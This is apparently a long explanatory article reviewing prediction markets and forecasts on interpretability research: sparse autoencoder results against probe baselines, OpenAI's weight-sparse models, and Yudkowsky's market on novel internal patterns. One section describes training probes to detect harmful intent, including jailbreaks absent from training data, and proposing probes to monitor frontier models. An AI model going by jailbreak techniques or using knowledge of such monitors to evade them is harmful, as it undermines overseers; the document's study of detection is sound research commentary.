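Casper had made a more detailed set of forecasts on 5 May 2024, shortly before Anthropic published a paper applying SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model. He listed ten things the paper might do and gave each a probability *p*. Afterwards he scored the paper by adding 1 − *p* for each thing it did and subtracting *p* for each thing it did not do.

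| What the paper might do | Casper's probability | Did it, according to Casper? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people check whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Change the model's behaviour by adjusting hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| Show a hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tune the model through the SAE, beating standard low-cost methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
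| Show that running a model through its SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in that data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Find and fix a new bug that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Use an SAE to detect anomalies without having seen examples | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
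| Make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **374%** | **3 of 10** | **−0.74** |

The score equals the number of things the paper did minus the sum of Casper's probabilities, which here is 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. It measures whether the paper did more or less than he expected, and has little to do with how accurate his forecasts were. They were very accurate, since everything he put above 50% happened and nothing he put below 50% did. His Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was about 0.02, where 0 is perfect and forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25.

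Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed. He began to wonder whether "safety washing" (research that mainly makes a company look responsible) explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. The score only weakly supports this. If the ten outcomes were independent, his own probabilities implied a 33% chance that the paper would do none of the last seven things, so a result like −0.74 was quite likely even if they were exactly right.

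Whether the score is positive or negative also depends on one judgement. Casper didn't give the paper credit for finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, because Anthropic had not compared its edits with other methods. When a commenter asked whether the paper's steering examples were a practical task, Casper replied that they were good experiments and that he had therefore counted them as a useful type of task, but that Anthropic had picked edits that suited the method and had no baseline. About competitiveness, his original prediction said only that the result would need it "in order to be useful". A judge who read this as a comment and not a condition could have given the paper the point, raising its score to +0.26.

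Another commenter thought the criticism was too strong, because it was important to learn whether SAEs would work on a large model at all. That question was the paper's main subject, and none of the ten predictions covered it.

### "The next SAE paper"

Later in 2024, Casper published eight new predictions, this time about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. He now wrote the baseline into every item, so each result had to be competitive with a suitable alternative:

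- **60%:** finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data.
- **20% each:** finding new attacks on the model's inputs, and detecting anomalies.
- **15% each:** fixing a harmful behaviour that was clearly not in the training data, fine-tuning through small changes to SAE features, and making arbitrary edits.
- **10% each:** using SAE features for adversarial attacks or training, and making the model robust against harmful behaviours not in the training data.

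Casper had put the first of these at 25% in May, without an explicit requirement to match other methods, so he had become much more optimistic. The eight probabilities also help explain why 63% looked low to him. If they were independent, a single paper had an 87% chance of doing at least one of the eight. Nanda's market allowed a whole year and any downstream task, although it required SAEs to beat the baselines, not just compete with them.

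Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected that the probabilities, which sum to 165%, were too high. If his colleagues got a good result on any one item, Shah wrote, they would probably publish it by itself. Their next SAE paper might also report negative results, describe a use that Casper had not listed, or not be about practical uses. He thought the sum should be well under 100%, at least if the next paper came from DeepMind.

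More broadly, Shah argued that "next SAE paper" is a fragile criterion because it depends on what a team puts in one publication. If a lab publishes three good results together, the paper does three things on the list, but if it publishes them separately, the next paper does only one. Shah recommended asking whether each thing would happen by a given date.

Casper replied that 165% meant he expected the next paper to do 1.65 of the eight things, which still seemed reasonable to him. But he conceded that Shah had a good point and promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well. Under his scoring rule, such a paper would get 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, slightly better than the paper he had just criticised.

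A third participant defended Casper, suggesting he obviously meant the next *big* paper, which would not be a negative result. DeepMind's most prominent statement on SAEs in the following months was a negative result, which the team posted as informal notes because it didn't think the material suited a paper. A judge could plausibly have skipped the notes because they weren't a paper, or scored them at −1.65. No scoring of the eight predictions has turned up.

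### Eight out of ten within a year

Zvi Mowshowitz turned Casper's original list into a Manifold market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. Public work by anyone counted until 26 May 2025, which avoided the problem with "next paper". The work had to use a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet, for example one no more than 20 points below it on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

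Two days after the deadline, Mowshowitz commented that he presumed the answer was no but would wait briefly in case anyone wanted to argue otherwise. He resolved the market to no on 2 June. It had 18 traders and about M2,800 in trades.

This was a fair way to settle the market, but the threshold made the answer easy to guess. Mowshowitz wrote in the description that the first three accomplishments had already happened, so a yes needed five of the remaining seven. Casper had given none of those seven more than a 25% chance. The table shows the chance of reaching different thresholds if the seven were independent. Casper's probabilities were for one paper, so the last column doubles them to allow for a year of work by everyone.

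| Threshold | Needed from the last seven | Chance at Casper's probabilities | Chance if each were twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 1 | 67% | 92% |
| 5 of 10 | 2 | 26% | 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 3 | 6% | 32% |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 8 of 10 | 5 | 0.06% | 1.6% |

A threshold of four or five would have left real doubt about the outcome. The threshold was eight, so the market would have resolved no even if SAEs had achieved four of the seven harder goals, which would have been a major success for the method. It would also have resolved no if they had achieved none. Mowshowitz did not have to say how many had been achieved, so the resolution doesn't distinguish between these cases.

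Traders were less sure of a no than the table suggests they should have been. A copy of the market from 9 April 2025 shows a price of 16%, with seven weeks to go. If the seven accomplishments were independent and equally likely, each would have needed about a 46% chance to justify that price. Casper's estimates averaged 14%. The accomplishments were probably not independent, since a general improvement in SAEs could have produced several at once, which would make a yes somewhat more likely. But the market had only 15 traders at that point, so the price may just reflect how few people were willing to tie up mana for a small profit.

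Another weakness of the criteria was that Mowshowitz copied Casper's predictions word for word, including the asides. Casper had written that two of the items, fine-tuning through an SAE and removing abilities by running a model through one, would not really be interpretability, but both still counted. He had also said it would be important for an SAE to beat a non-sparse autoencoder at anomaly detection, and it was unclear whether the market required this. Nobody had to settle the point because the count was presumably well below eight.

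### SAE probes against ordinary probes

While the market was open, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues were running the comparison that Nanda had asked about. Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which Nanda co-authored, tested whether SAEs help people build better probes.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets or addresses in Manhattan. For an ordinary probe, they trained a classifier directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an openly available Google model. For an SAE probe, they passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on only those. They hoped that a classifier trained on a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn spurious patterns when data was scarce or unreliable.

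To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose a classifier the way an engineer might. They tried five standard kinds, kept whichever did best on a validation set, and tested that one on fresh examples. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

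With plenty of balanced data, the engineer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because a probe sometimes does well on the validation set by luck and gets chosen over a better one.

The team then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- **Less data:** they cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
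- **Wrong labels:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Unfamiliar test data:** on eight tasks, they changed the test examples, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

For the first two, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average at any setting. For the last two, the validation set no longer resembled the test set, so the team compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, a standard simple classifier. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels and usually did worse on unfamiliar data. The main results also held for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

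Another possible advantage of SAEs is that people can read descriptions of the features a probe uses. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this helped them spot mislabelled data and misleading patterns, but simpler methods then found much the same problems. SAE probes also improved when they could use activations from a whole passage rather than only its last token, but most of that advantage disappeared in comparison with a probe that learned how much weight to give each token.

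In an earlier write-up, after a two-week project under Nanda's supervision, the same two lead researchers had argued that probing might be a real use for SAEs. Better baselines and further tests changed their minds. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, posted in March 2025, they still thought future SAEs might help, but said this was different from believing that current ones are great.

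### Google DeepMind changes course

Later that month, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reported similar results from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. Conmy created the market on Anthropic's SAE training described earlier. The team chose a task with obvious practical value, detecting whether a user intended harm.

The test included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. They expected an SAE probe with a few relevant features to do better on new examples than an ordinary probe, which might learn superficial patterns from the training data.

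Instead, ordinary linear probes were close to perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. SAE probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more of their accuracy on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap without closing it.

SAEs did help the researchers clean their data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data before the final comparison. This helped the ordinary probes too, so the results somewhat understate the value of SAEs. The team thought they could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

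After these experiments, and similar failures elsewhere, Smith and colleagues moved most of their effort away from SAEs, though they still liked them for exploring unexplained behaviour. They reasoned that no single failure proved much, but that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said more bluntly that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team had been trying to improve metrics without knowing if the technique was useful.

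### Did the experiments test the right thing?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, accepted the results but disagreed about what they meant. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. The experiments tested the hypothesis that classifiers do better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, and that hypothesis could be false no matter how well an SAE identifies those concepts.

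One commenter made the related point that an SAE loses some information when it rebuilds activations, so a probe limited to its features starts at a disadvantage. The commenter also said that the model's representation of "harmful intent" may differ slightly from the benchmark's definition. An SAE feature that matched the model's version would then lose to a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, despite being more faithful to the model. The DeepMind team itself had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should win. But a researcher there replied to Marks that people need to detect harm, and if linear probes can do it while SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs.

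Marks thought a fairer test would use human understanding of the features. He and his colleagues had studied a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when guessing people's occupations from their biographies. They used SAE features to remove the gender signal without any data that separated gender from occupation, which few other methods could do. But simply deleting the gendered words later worked well too. Marks granted that the task had been easier than it looked, though he still expected interpretability to help with similar problems.

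The argument also affects what a "no" on Nanda's market would have meant. Linear probes work on a model's activations, so the winning baseline was, in a broad sense, an interpretability method. The DeepMind team suggested using such probes to monitor frontier models with little compute. Marks would not call a probe interpretability if engineers used only its output and never examined what it had learned. Under the broad definition, SAEs lost to another interpretability method, but under Marks's, the result was evidence that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than its supporters had thought.

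### Later results in favour of SAEs

Some later work is more encouraging for SAEs. Simple baselines had beaten them at steering on the AxBench benchmark, but *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page of comic verse about interpretability, cites a newer paper that replied with evidence that SAEs can outperform those baselines. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher describes leaving Claude to improve SAEs on a synthetic benchmark. Their F1 score, which combines how many of the right features an SAE detects with how few false alarms it raises, rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and then reached 0.97, matching a logistic regression probe. This is a large improvement, but it only ties the baseline on artificial data, and Nanda's market required a win on a practical task.

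Anthropic has also continued to use SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes work on a new variety and describes SAEs as a valuable tool. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* argues that researchers who abandoned SAEs overcorrected. Neither a lab's continued use of SAEs nor a belief in their promise would settle a question about whether SAEs beat baselines.

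### What would have counted as a win?

Most of the evidence from the year after Nanda opened his market favours no, but a generous judge could have found grounds for yes. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues switched off SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. This worked better than the baselines when little labelled data was available. If the result fell within the market's year, it might have been enough for a yes under a rule requiring only one successful task. The DeepMind team considered such successes niche or contrived, and a rule requiring an important task might have excluded this one.

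Anthropic's researchers had also found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that a better ordinary probe could often match SAE probes of that kind. Whether the original result should still count depends on whether "baselines" means those its authors tried or the best anyone found before the deadline. The timing of the decision could also matter, because the two-week probing project looked like a success when its authors first wrote it up. A creator who resolved the market then could have recorded a yes that the same researchers' later work would have contradicted.

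## What happened to the questions about OpenAI releasing an interpretable model?

Mira created two markets about OpenAI and interpretability, both with deadlines at the end of 2024, and both resolved no. The first was about whether OpenAI would share the weights of a model built to be interpretable. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and study its internals. The second was about a technical report on a model built for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems follow human intentions. About ten months after the deadline, OpenAI released a set of models that met most of the first market's conditions.

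### A loose question about GPT-4

The two markets grew out of a dispute on Manifold in March 2023. The user NiplavYushtun had asked whether OpenAI would give alignment researchers access to a model "intended to be useful for alignment research" before 2025. OpenAI had said it planned to do this once it trained such a model. When OpenAI released GPT-4, Mira pointed out that it could already help researchers with code and project plans, and so seemed to qualify.

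NiplavYushtun had meant a model made primarily for alignment but had not written that down, and wondered whether other users would disapprove of changing the criteria. Mira, who had bet on yes, suggested resolving the market to yes and starting a new one. Mira added that the traders on the other side were mostly bots and would not object.

Mira also proposed 14 narrower questions, about half of them written by ChatGPT, and turned several into markets. NiplavYushtun then resolved the original market to yes on 27 March. Mira thought OpenAI was very unlikely to give competitors the weights of its expensive models after taking so much money from Microsoft, but that it might release a "toy model" if alignment researchers became a public relations problem.

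### What each clause was for

The criteria for the weights market are long, and most of them close a loophole that a looser question would have left open.

| Condition for a yes | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The weights go to Anthropic, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for Human Compatible AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or Conjecture; a public release also counts | Arguments about who is an alignment researcher |
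| Letting outsiders probe a model's capabilities ("red-teaming") does not count | A yes from a routine test before launch |
| The model's primary goal is to make its workings easier to understand | A yes from a general-purpose model, as happened with GPT-4 |
| The model was not already out when the market opened | A new label on an old model |
| An accompanying article emphasises interpretability | Traders inferring a purpose that OpenAI never stated |
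| A technical report gives interpretability benchmarks that can judge other language models | A claim of interpretability that nobody can compare with anything |
| The model is competitive with language models at most two years behind it | A transparent model that is too weak to matter |
| OpenAI, one of its executives or a major investor announces or confirms the transfer | A full yes based on rumour |

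The performance floor was necessary because Mira defined "language model" broadly, as any algorithm that assigns probabilities to sequences of words or characters. That includes a Markov chain, which in its simplest form picks each word from a table of the words that tend to follow the previous one. Anyone can read the table, but the program is nearly useless. Mira gave the Markov chain as an example of what the floor would exclude.

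Mira also planned for a secret transfer. If journalists or OpenAI employees gave credible evidence of one that OpenAI had not confirmed, the market would stay open for six more months and then resolve to 50%. The criteria give the new date as 1 June 2025, only five months after the deadline, and do not specify what would happen if OpenAI confirmed the transfer during the extension. Because of this clause, the price also depended on the chance of a credible but unconfirmed transfer. A trader who saw a 4% chance of a confirmed transfer and a 6% chance of a credible but unconfirmed one should have valued a YES share at 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.06, or M0.07.

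The condition for a no was weaker because it required that none of the organisations received the weights, which no outsider could verify. Mira used a better version in Manifold's *Will OpenAI give early access to GPT-5 to any of these alignment organizations?*, where a no required only that nobody had publicly announced such access.

The market would resolve N/A if OpenAI ceased to exist, or if the listed organisations merged, dissolved or restructured so much that the question lost its meaning. The same clause appears in Manifold's *Will OpenAI + an AI alignment organization announce a major breakthrough in AI alignment?*, another of Mira's markets. A trader there thought it odd that the market wouldn't resolve to no if OpenAI disappeared. Mira replied that a no would mix up "their research failed" with "their business failed", and that people could bet on the business in a separate market.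 Mira conceded that splitting questions ties up more of traders' mana.

OpenAI stayed in business, but in 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The N/A clause did not cover this. One trader mentioned the dissolution when buying M400 of NO shares in the market on the technical report.

### The market on a technical report

In the comments on Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a technical report on a model designed for AI alignment research?*, Mira said the report had to be aimed at alignment researchers outside OpenAI and be detailed enough for them to implement the techniques. The question did not require OpenAI to share any weights.

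The report also had to include interpretability benchmarks. The user firstuserhere hesitated to bet more on yes because it was unclear what would qualify, and asked whether a newly invented measure would count. Mira was willing to accept any benchmark that OpenAI presented as a target for everyone to optimise and that also set the model apart from others. The requirement was meant only to make OpenAI commit to a definition of "useful", the word that had caused the trouble over GPT-4. If people still seriously disagreed about a report, the market would resolve to a percentage.

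### Two releases before the deadline

OpenAI released interpretability work twice in 2024, but neither release came close to resolving the questions as yes. *Transformer Debugger* (2024), a forum post from March, describes the first, a program the Superalignment team built for investigating circuits in small language models. A researcher could ask why a model produced one word rather than another, see which components contributed, and intervene in the model as it ran to test the explanation.

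A trader on the weights market linked to the program's code and judged it to be a tool for debugging models, not a model. That seems right under Mira's definitions. *Transformer Debugger* describes using sparse autoencoders, which have their own weights, but these autoencoders do not assign probabilities to text.

The second release came in June. The blogger Willison (2024) reported in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that OpenAI had used sparse autoencoders to break GPT-4's activations into 16 million patterns, many of them interpretable, and had published a paper and code. The research was on a model that OpenAI had built for general use and released before Mira's markets opened, so it failed the purpose test in both markets and the rule against older models.

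### A market without its creator

By the time the weights market was due to resolve, Mira's account no longer existed. A trader wrote on Manifold, "@mods deleted account needs resolving", and the market resolved to no on 16 January. The page does not show who resolved it, but it was presumably a moderator. Manifold tells moderators to try to get a missing creator to resolve an unclear market, even if that takes a couple of months. This market's outcome was clear, so it was easier to settle than other questions that had lost their judge.

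Manifold's pages don't give the year of each resolution, but the weights market most likely resolved in 2025. Someone had also asked moderators to resolve the market on early access to GPT-5, which resolved to no on 11 February. This must have been in 2025, just after the deadline, because a copy of Manifold's page from 7 February 2026 already shows the result. Moderators were probably working through Mira's expired markets that winter.

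The technical report market resolved to no on 1 January, probably in 2025. A copy of Manifold's page from 11 April 2025 shows the market still open, at 8%, but the copy was probably out of date, since it also offers new users sweepcash, which Manifold had dropped two weeks earlier. If the copy was current, the market resolved a year late, in 2026.

### OpenAI's sparse models arrive late

One trader thought the weights market was unlikely to resolve yes because OpenAI would have to find a way of building interpretable models that other researchers had missed, invest in it, and feel comfortable releasing the result. OpenAI released such models in November 2025.

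In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made it easier to trace what the neuron did.

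To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in Python code. In one, the model had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary "dense" models that predicted text about equally well.

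The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and a third component copied that information to the end of the text. Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. Very long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

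### Would these models have counted?

OpenAI released the weights to everyone, which under Mira's rules counts as giving them to the named organisations. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* offers one model with about 0.4 billion weights for download under an open licence. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* provides the rest, including three dense models for comparison. The download page showed about 1,300 downloads in a month and listed no company hosting the model for users, so even a yes resolution would have been poor evidence of use in deployed systems.

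The models were also new and pass the purpose test. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) meets the requirement for an article, since it is entirely about interpretability, but it appeared on 13 November 2025, 317 days after the deadline.

The benchmark requirement is less clear-cut, but I think the models would have met it. Gao and colleagues applied their tasks and their measure of circuit size to dense models as well as sparse ones, so the benchmark can be used on other language models, at least those that handle Python and have available weights. They acknowledged that compact circuits do not fully capture what people mean by interpretability. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), uses one of the sparse models as a test case but applies its own checks of whether a single weight is interpretable.

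Resolving the technical report market as yes would have been harder to justify. Mira had wanted the paper to present circuit size as a target for the whole field, and it does not clearly do so. The paper describes the training method in detail, but the guide that OpenAI published with the code has only the word "todo" where it should link to the exact training settings.

The sparse models would probably have failed the performance floor, which applied to both markets. OpenAI trained them only on Python code, and they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. By November 2023, two years before the sparse models' release, leading language models could hold a conversation and write working programs. A forum post by one of the researchers, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, gives the long-term goal as a fully interpretable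 model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so even if OpenAI reached that goal, it would still be well short of the floor on a strict reading.

However, Mira never specified which older models or which benchmarks to use. Researchers often release tiny language models for experiments, and a sparse model might match one from 2024 at predicting Python code. A trader could also have argued that the floor was meant only to exclude models as crude as a Markov chain. The sparse models are better than that, since they can track which quotation mark opened a passage, and a program that uses only the previous word cannot.

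If OpenAI had released the same models a year earlier, moderators might have had to settle this argument without Mira. The weights market's criteria provided for a poll only to decide which organisations counted. Under Manifold's rules, the market would have resolved N/A unless three moderators agreed on how to read the performance floor.

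## Can a market judge whether a model has been understood?

Anyone could have checked whether OpenAI had released a model, but it is harder to tell whether a model has been understood. The creators of four markets on this question chose very different criteria.

| Creator | What would count as a yes | Who decides | Deadline | Latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | One useful pattern that AI and cognitive science did not know in 2006 | Yudkowsky | End of 2026 | 11% (Dec 2025) |
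| Leo Gao | A model that people fully understand | Probably Gao | 2028 | None found |
| Ihor Kendiukhov | Broad agreement among researchers that they have "solved" GPT-2 | Kendiukhov | None in the criteria | 33% (April 2026) |
| vluzko | Ten working parts, with evidence that the model uses them | vluzko | 2028 | None found |

### What Yudkowsky will not count

The largest of these by far is Yudkowsky's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*. The question requires that the pattern's "semantics", roughly what it represents and how, were unfamiliar in 2006. Yudkowsky chose 2006 as an arbitrary point before the rise of deep learning, the approach behind today's language models.

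His description starts from an experiment on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Researchers said they had found where it stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France. By altering that part of the model, they could make it act as if the tower were in Rome. Yudkowsky does not count this discovery, because programmers of "good old-fashioned AI", which relied on handwritten symbols and rules, could have recorded the same fact as *in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome)*. GPT-J could also explain how to get to the tower from Berlin, but the researchers had not shown how it did that.

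Yudkowsky rules out several other discoveries in advance:

- **Spatial coordinates:** a model might store the tower's position as a point and France as a region around it. He would call finding this a triumph, but video games used the same idea long before 2006.
- **Older statistical methods:** these include linear regression and the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new case by looking up the most similar old ones.
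- **Algorithms from biology and neuroscience:** one example is temporal-difference learning, in which a system corrects an earlier prediction using a later one.

That leaves whatever allows a language model to invent a funny joke or hold a realistic conversation, which none of these methods could do. Two replies at the top of the thread, evidently Yudkowsky's, add that a discovery has to teach people something about representation in general, not just reveal something nobody knew was inside language models.

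This makes the market a poor guide to adoption. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives two reasons to reverse-engineer an AI. The first is to learn how it works, which might also help explain human thought. The second is to find and redesign the circuits behind faults such as dishonesty. Yudkowsky's market is about the first reason. A lab could run a flawless lie detector on every customer conversation, and the market would still resolve no if the detector relied on an idea from 2005.

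### From 34% to 11%

Yudkowsky's market fell from 34% in January 2025 to 20% by 24 November and 11% by 14 December, when it had 802 traders and about M470,000 in trades. Roughly M40,000 of that came in the last three weeks, compared with M70,000 in the ten months before, so a few large bets may have caused the final drop. None of the saved comments explains it.

A copy of Yudkowsky's page dated May 2026 shows 26%, but this price is almost certainly out of date. The copy lists 789 traders and M400,000 in trades, both lower than in November 2025, and these totals don't normally fall. The latest reliable price is therefore the 11%, which is almost a year old. Yudkowsky does not seem to have announced a decision.

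The price is an estimate of what Yudkowsky will decide, which can differ from the chance that someone has found a new pattern. A trader might think there is a 50% chance that someone has found one, but only a 22% chance that Yudkowsky would accept the discovery if they had. For this trader, a YES share would be worth 0.5 × 0.22, or M0.11.

### Arguments over what was new

One trader on Yudkowsky's market linked to *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, a study of how models keep track of which facts in a text belong to which person. It found that when a text says Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Bangkok, models attach a matching tag to the activations for "Alice" and "Paris", and a different one to those for "Bob" and "Bangkok". Another trader, who had bet on no, replied that old-fashioned AI already did this with expressions like *lives(Alice, Paris)*, and saw the study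 as a step towards rediscovering all of the old methods.

The tags differ from those expressions in that they are vectors (lists of numbers) in a continuous space, and two tags that lie close together are harder to tell apart. But this idea was not new in 2006 either, since the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had published a way of binding symbols with vectors in 1990.

A trader who had bought M100 of YES quoted a stronger candidate. Researchers had trained linear transformers, simplified relatives of the networks in language models, to solve a mathematical problem with noisy data. They then reverse-engineered the algorithm the networks had learned and described it as novel. The algorithm used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and rescaled its steps according to the amount of noise.

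I doubt this would be enough to resolve the question as yes. Yudkowsky's criteria require a pattern in a text transformer or large language model, and these networks did not process text. Momentum and adaptive step sizes also predate 2006, so the new part was how the algorithm combined them.

Another participant had raised this problem in general terms, suggesting that everything in a language model might consist of about a dozen familiar things. The outcome would then depend on how the model organises them, but the systems that organise them might consist of the same dozen things.

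The clearest guidance came after David Johnston asked whether it would count if researchers extracted much better causal models from a language model, or found that it used a slightly different notion of "intervention". Causal models predict what will happen if someone intervenes in a system. Yudkowsky evidently replied that a different notion of intervention, or a more compact way to represent one, would definitely count, but that new knowledge in a familiar format would not.

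A trader who spent M3,000 on YES, moving the price from 32% to 35%, asked why two well-known advances didn't count. The first was representing a word's meaning through its relationship to other words, and the second was scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with a model's size, training data and computation. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have answered, but neither advance seems likely to meet his criteria. Researchers were already modelling words using the words that appear near them before 2006, and scaling laws don't describe anything inside a model.

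### Could full understanding still resolve as no?

Victor Levoso, who had worked on interpretability and claimed to be the market's top bettor on yes, expected the field to advance quickly. Levoso argued that few people apart from the researcher Chris Olah and his team had seriously tried interpretability until recently, and that simple ideas such as using autoencoders to find features tended to work. Explaining a joke, for example, seemed to Levoso a narrow enough task for researchers to analyze piece by piece, and Levoso thought an Anthropic paper might do something like this by 2026.

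Levoso also thought that something would be wrong with the criteria if researchers came to understand everything language models can do that older AI could not, and the market still did not resolve yes. In that case, Levoso thought, Yudkowsky's idea of a pattern unknown in 2006 would probably be incoherent.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because full understanding might reveal that language models use only familiar methods, in enormous numbers and in combinations no programmer would have written. A "no" would then be coherent, and the discovery behind it would be surprising.

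Levoso's example exposes a conflict in the market's description. Yudkowsky writes that he intends to predict that nobody will have "any inkling" of the thinking that lets language models do so much more than the AI of 2006. In Levoso's example, people would have far more than an inkling, so this prediction would be false and the market should resolve yes, but it should resolve no under the formal test, which requires an unfamiliar pattern.

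Levoso asked Yudkowsky for the simplest example of a behaviour that would lead to a yes if people fully understood it. Yudkowsky answered, "Being able to talk like a person." Manifold's summary tool added this to the description on 27 January 2025. Levoso was thinking of choosing a project that could settle the market and, because this target was so broad, asked for something smaller. Levoso had been studying small chess-playing models but doubted they would qualify, because people already knew how to build chess engines. No narrower example appears in the thread.

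### The judge's own bet

Yudkowsky had bet NO in his own market, but he later sold his M564 of shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The sale removed his financial stake, but he also has a public position on how well people understand AI. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, dismisses as ridiculous a claim by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. The firm made this claim to the US president in 2023 and later to the UK Parliament. The supplement quotes Neel Nanda, who said almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false.

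This is only weak evidence of how Yudkowsky will rule. The firm's claim was about the whole problem, while a yes resolution requires just one new pattern, so a person could easily reject the claim and still accept a new discovery.

### Three findings from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, decides when to start a new line in text with a maximum line length. The model estimates how many characters the current line contains, works out how many more will fit, and compares this with the length of the next word. It represents the character count as a position on a curve that looks like a helix when plotted in three dimensions. The researchers confirmed the role of the activations that represent this count by removing and altering them. They also found that a simple rule based on the remaining space and the next word's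 length placed line breaks in real text with high accuracy.

The steps were familiar in 2006, when every word processor could wrap a line. The helix is more unusual, since few programmers would store a number that way. But Yudkowsky excludes ideas from neuroscience, and neuroscientists had known since the 1970s about brain cells that each respond to a particular place and together represent an animal's position. A generous judge could still call the helix a new format for numbers, by analogy with Yudkowsky's answer about interventions.

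In 2026, Anthropic researchers reported finding a small set of internal patterns that Claude can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning, unlike most of its processing. Each pattern corresponds to a word, which Claude may have "on its mind" without including it in its output. *J-Space* (2026), a commentary on the work, asks what is new, since Anthropic had already traced hidden multi-step reasoning and the planning of poems in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

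The researchers compared these patterns to a "global workspace", which creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky's market. In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared space with limited room, where many other processes in the brain can use it. Finding such a workspace in a language model may be a major result, but under Yudkowsky's clarification, discovering that a model contains a familiar kind of representation isn't enough.

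Sarfati and colleagues (2026) report the third finding in *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*. They gave a model a series of integers and found curved regions of its activation space that held its estimates of the series' mean and variance (a measure of spread). Steering the activations along a curve changed the estimated mean without affecting the estimated variance, at least within a certain range. This could make steering more precise, but estimating a mean and a variance is ordinary statistics, and much older than 2006.

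All three findings therefore point towards no, and I expect that outcome unless someone has found something stranger. The criteria also make a yes hard to reach, because people usually explain an unfamiliar mechanism by comparing it with familiar ones. The better researchers explain a pattern, the more easily a judge can say that the idea behind it already existed.

### Gao's market on full understanding

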